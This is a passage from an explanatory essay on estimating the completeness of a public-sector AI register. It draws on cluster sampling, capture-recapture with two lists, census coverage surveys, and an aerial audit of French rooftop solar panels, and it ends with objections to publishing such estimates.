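where M is the number of bodies (200), k is the number inspected (40), and s² is the variance of the number of unregistered systems per inspected body (about 23.3). The standard error is about 136, and the 95% interval runs from about 983 to 1,517 systems. The register is then somewhere between 33% and 51% complete.

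An analyst who treated the 150 systems as independent draws, ignoring which body each came from, would get an interval of about 1,143 to 1,357, less than half as wide. Inspecting 80 bodies with a similar pattern would give an interval of about 1,086 to 1,414 after accounting for the grouping of systems by body.

One very large ministry can also distort the result, because if it is sampled, the formula multiplies its unregistered systems by five. The regulator can avoid this by inspecting all of the few largest bodies and sampling only from the others. Doerfler and colleagues note that an analyst can estimate each group separately, then add up the totals and the variances.

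### When inspectors miss systems or the list misses bodies

Inspectors who arrive with a copy of the register will easily confirm the 100 registered systems but may overlook some of the 150 unregistered ones. If they found only 120 of these, the estimate would fall to 500 + 120 / 0.2, or 1,100, and the register would look 45% complete. Inspectors who mistook ordinary software for AI would make the estimate too high.

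The method that Ge and colleagues proposed in 2023 corrects for such errors when the error rates are known. They designed it for disease tests, whose manufacturers publish error rates, but nobody publishes them for AI inspections. To estimate them, a regulator could send a second team to some of the same bodies without telling it what the first team had found. But if both teams missed the same well-hidden systems, the comparison would underestimate how often inspections miss systems.

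A random sample can also reveal false entries on the register. Ge and colleagues (2022) studied the same Atlanta patients but started from 83 hospital-reported recurrences, some of them unconfirmed. The random sample included 17 of these patients, and reviewers confirmed recurrence in 14 (82%). Correcting for the false reports lowered the estimate from 178.2 recurrences to 156.2, with an interval of 118.5 to 198.8. AI inspectors could similarly record how many of a body's register entries describe systems it no longer uses.

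The list of bodies may be incomplete too. If another 20 bodies use AI at the same average rate as the 200, they have about 125 systems, and the sample could not have included any of them. The estimate of 1,250 would still be right for the 200 bodies, but it would be too low for the whole public sector.

The US National Agricultural Statistics Service (NASS) has this problem with farms. The mailing list for its *2022 Census of Agriculture* had 2,879,343 records, but as NASS said of an earlier census, its list is "never complete". To measure the gap, NASS surveys randomly selected tracts of land and looks for farms missing from the list. This works because every farm occupies land. The closest equivalent for AI might be a random sample of government payments, which could lead inspectors to bodies missing from their list, but not to free tools.

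Even the land survey counted too few farms. In *On the Feasibility of Using NASS's Sampling List Frame*, Abreu, Lamas and colleagues attribute the undercount to the survey misclassifying agricultural tracts as non-agricultural. An inspector who decides too quickly that an office has no AI would make the same mistake.

### Coverage surveys after a census

National censuses are the largest inventories that governments check in this way. To check the 2020 US census, the Census Bureau chose a random sample of city blocks and other small areas. By March 2020, it had compiled its own list of addresses there without using the census list. The sample had about 161,000 addresses. Interviewers began questioning the residents in September, and the Bureau then searched the census for each person.

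According to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023), the census total was 0.24% below the survey's estimate, a difference that chance could explain. But the census had missed 5.8% of people. Duplicates, other wrong entries and records that statisticians had filled in for people they knew little about almost offset these omissions. The census also had a net undercount of 4.99% for Hispanic people and a net overcount of 1.64% for non-Hispanic white people. An AI register with 1,250 entries in a country with 1,250 systems could similarly contain many retired systems and lack many current ones.

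Some people at randomly sampled addresses refuse to answer, so the people interviewed are not quite a random sample. In 2020 interviewers got no interview at 16.8% of the occupied addresses, up from 3.6% in 2010. Britain's Office for National Statistics says that a census and its coverage survey cannot be fully independent in practice. People who ignore the census may also be more likely to ignore the survey, which would make the estimated population too low.

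The ONS checks for this with a separate estimate of the number of households. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, it adjusted the results for five local authorities, whereas in 2011 it had adjusted the results for all of them. The 2021 count was 97% of the final estimate. An AI regulator that inspected only organisations that agreed to an inspection would have a worse problem, since those with something to hide could refuse.

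Matching by clerks cut the share of people who appeared to be missing from the British census from 6.9% to 2.7%. Software matched 93.1% of the survey's records of people to the census, and the ONS had matched 97.3% after a team of 50 clerks worked on the rest.

### An audit of rooftop solar panels

Kasmi and colleagues audited a French registry without visiting anyone. The national grid operator keeps a record of small solar installations connected to the grid, and the researchers compared it with aerial photographs. Their software found 589,623 apparent rooftop systems, with a total capacity of 2.90 gigawatts. Some of these were not solar panels, and the software had missed many real ones, so they corrected the figure:

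estimated capacity = detected capacity × precision / recall.

Nationally, precision (the share of detections that were real) was 82%, and recall (the share of real systems that the software found) was 61%. To measure them, the researchers used 18,023 detections that they checked by eye and 13,847 installations located without the software. They made the correction separately in each of 93 areas and added up the results.

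The national estimate was 4.03 gigawatts, with a 99% interval of 3.96 to 4.11. The registry had 3.90 gigawatts for the same dates, so it looked about 97% complete. But in Corse-du-Sud, in the south of Corsica, it had only 39% of the estimated capacity. Kasmi and colleagues flagged an area only if the registry's figure was outside the 99% interval for that area. The figure was below the interval in 25 areas and above it in eight.

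Eighteen of the 25 areas still had missing capacity under stricter assumptions. The researchers traced 45% of the missing capacity in those areas to places where small local companies distribute electricity and report to the registry through their own channels. An AI register that relies on hundreds of agencies to report their own systems could have similar gaps, which would not show up in a high national completeness figure.

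The local gaps are better established than the national total. The researchers assumed 5.5 square metres of panel per kilowatt to convert area into capacity, and other plausible values would turn the small national shortfall into a surplus. They measured precision on a random sample, but they measured recall on installations found in OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit, and in their own search of the photographs. If both sources favour panels that are easy to see, the true recall is lower than 61% and the estimate is too low. Recall was about the same for both sources, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this bias.

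The audit works because a roof looks the same from the air whether or not the owner has done the paperwork. Most AI systems can't be seen from outside the organisation that uses them, so an AI regulator would usually need the power to inspect.

### A minimum statement for regulators that can't inspect

A regulator without that power has to compare existing lists, and its estimate depends on assumptions that readers can't check unless it publishes them. The table is an invented example of the minimum it should publish.

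| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition and dates | AI systems that national public bodies had bought from outside suppliers and were using on June 30, 2026, except for defence and intelligence |
| Source of each list | The register (500 systems), which the bodies fill in themselves; published contract notices (200 systems), which the regulator's staff searched |
| Overlap | 80 on both lists, 420 on the register only, 120 in the notices only |
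| Matching error | A second check suggests that staff found between 85% and 100% of the true matches and made no false ones |
| Identifying assumption | The odds ratio between the lists is between 1 and 2. The same office often publishes the notice and fills in the register, and the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.8 in three agencies that disclosed all their purchases |
| Range of totals | About 920 to 2,260 systems, so the register is between 22% and 54% complete |

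If the odds ratio is 1 and staff missed no matches, the total would be 500 × 200 / 80, or 1,250 systems. If the odds ratio is 1 but staff missed 15% of the matches, the lists would share 94 systems and the total would be about 1,064. Allowing for chance lowers that to 920, the bottom of the range. If staff missed no matches but the odds ratio is 2, the total would be 1,880. Allowing for chance raises that to 2,260, the top of the range.

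The range is wide, but it supports the claim that the register is missing a large share of the systems. Better matching could raise the bottom of the range, and complete purchase records from more agencies could justify a lower limit on the odds ratio.

The statement should make clear whether it describes the regulator's full register or only the published part. In France, a privacy rule removes places with fewer than ten solar systems from the public version of the registry. That version seemed to have too little capacity in 32 areas, but in only eight after Kasmi and colleagues corrected for the rule.

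### Objections to publishing an estimate

Critics can object that a published estimate makes a guess look like a measurement. The British estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 trafficking victims, for example, did not account for the possibility that its model was wrong. Even the Census Bureau understated the uncertainty in its 2020 coverage survey. The National Academies found that the bureau had quantified only the sampling error, and recommended testing how much the results change under other plausible assumptions about matching and missing data.

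Publishing a range and the assumptions behind it answers most of this objection, although journalists may still quote the middle of the range. A regulator can make that less likely by rounding the figures and not giving a best estimate. If it can't defend any limit on the dependence between its lists, it should publish only the number of confirmed systems and call it a minimum.

A regulator that admits its register is incomplete may also look worse than one that says nothing. If two countries each have 500 entries and only one says its register is about 40% complete, newspapers will probably criticise that one. Census offices have accepted this risk. In *Census Bureau Releases 2020 Undercount and Overcount Rates by State* (2022), the U.S. Census Bureau's director called transparency "a critical aspect of scientific integrity". The results included an undercount of 5.04% in Arkansas and an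 overcount of 6.79% in Hawaii (Congressional Research Service, *The Post-Enumeration Survey of the Decennial Census*, 2025).

But the Census Bureau is in an easier position than most AI regulators because it has published such figures for decades and has no rival census to be compared with. A new regulator that has to defend its budget may reasonably fear the headlines that such a figure would produce. Legislators could remove the disadvantage by requiring every regulator to publish the same kind of statement.

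The last objection is that enforcement spoils later estimates. After the audit of 40 bodies, the regulator will want those bodies to register the 150 systems its inspectors found. The register will then have 650 entries, including all 250 systems in the inspected bodies. An analyst who compared the inspectors' findings with this updated register would conclude that the register was 100% complete.

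The regulator can prevent this by saving a dated copy of the register before the inspections and using only that copy for the estimate. It should also keep the selection secret until it has saved the copy. If the 40 bodies learned that inspectors were coming and quickly registered 50 of their unregistered systems, the register would have 550 entries and seem 60% complete. The two-list formula would give about 917 systems instead of 1,250. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing the random sample only after voluntary testing has closed, so that selection can't affect who volunteers.

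The following year, the regulator should draw a new sample from all 200 bodies, including those it has already inspected. If nothing else has changed, the updated register contains 650 of the 1,250 systems, and the new sample should show that it is about 52% complete. If the regulator sampled only the 160 bodies that inspectors had not visited, it would overestimate the total at 1,625, because the register is still 40% complete for those bodies and the regulator would be applying that figure to all 650 entries.

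A new random sample is independent of the register no matter how the register's entries were found, so enforcement doesn't bias the estimate. Enforcement does bias it when regulators choose whom to inspect by following up complaints or news reports. Their findings then depend on what other people have already noticed, and adding those findings to the register makes the register depend on the same complaints and reports.
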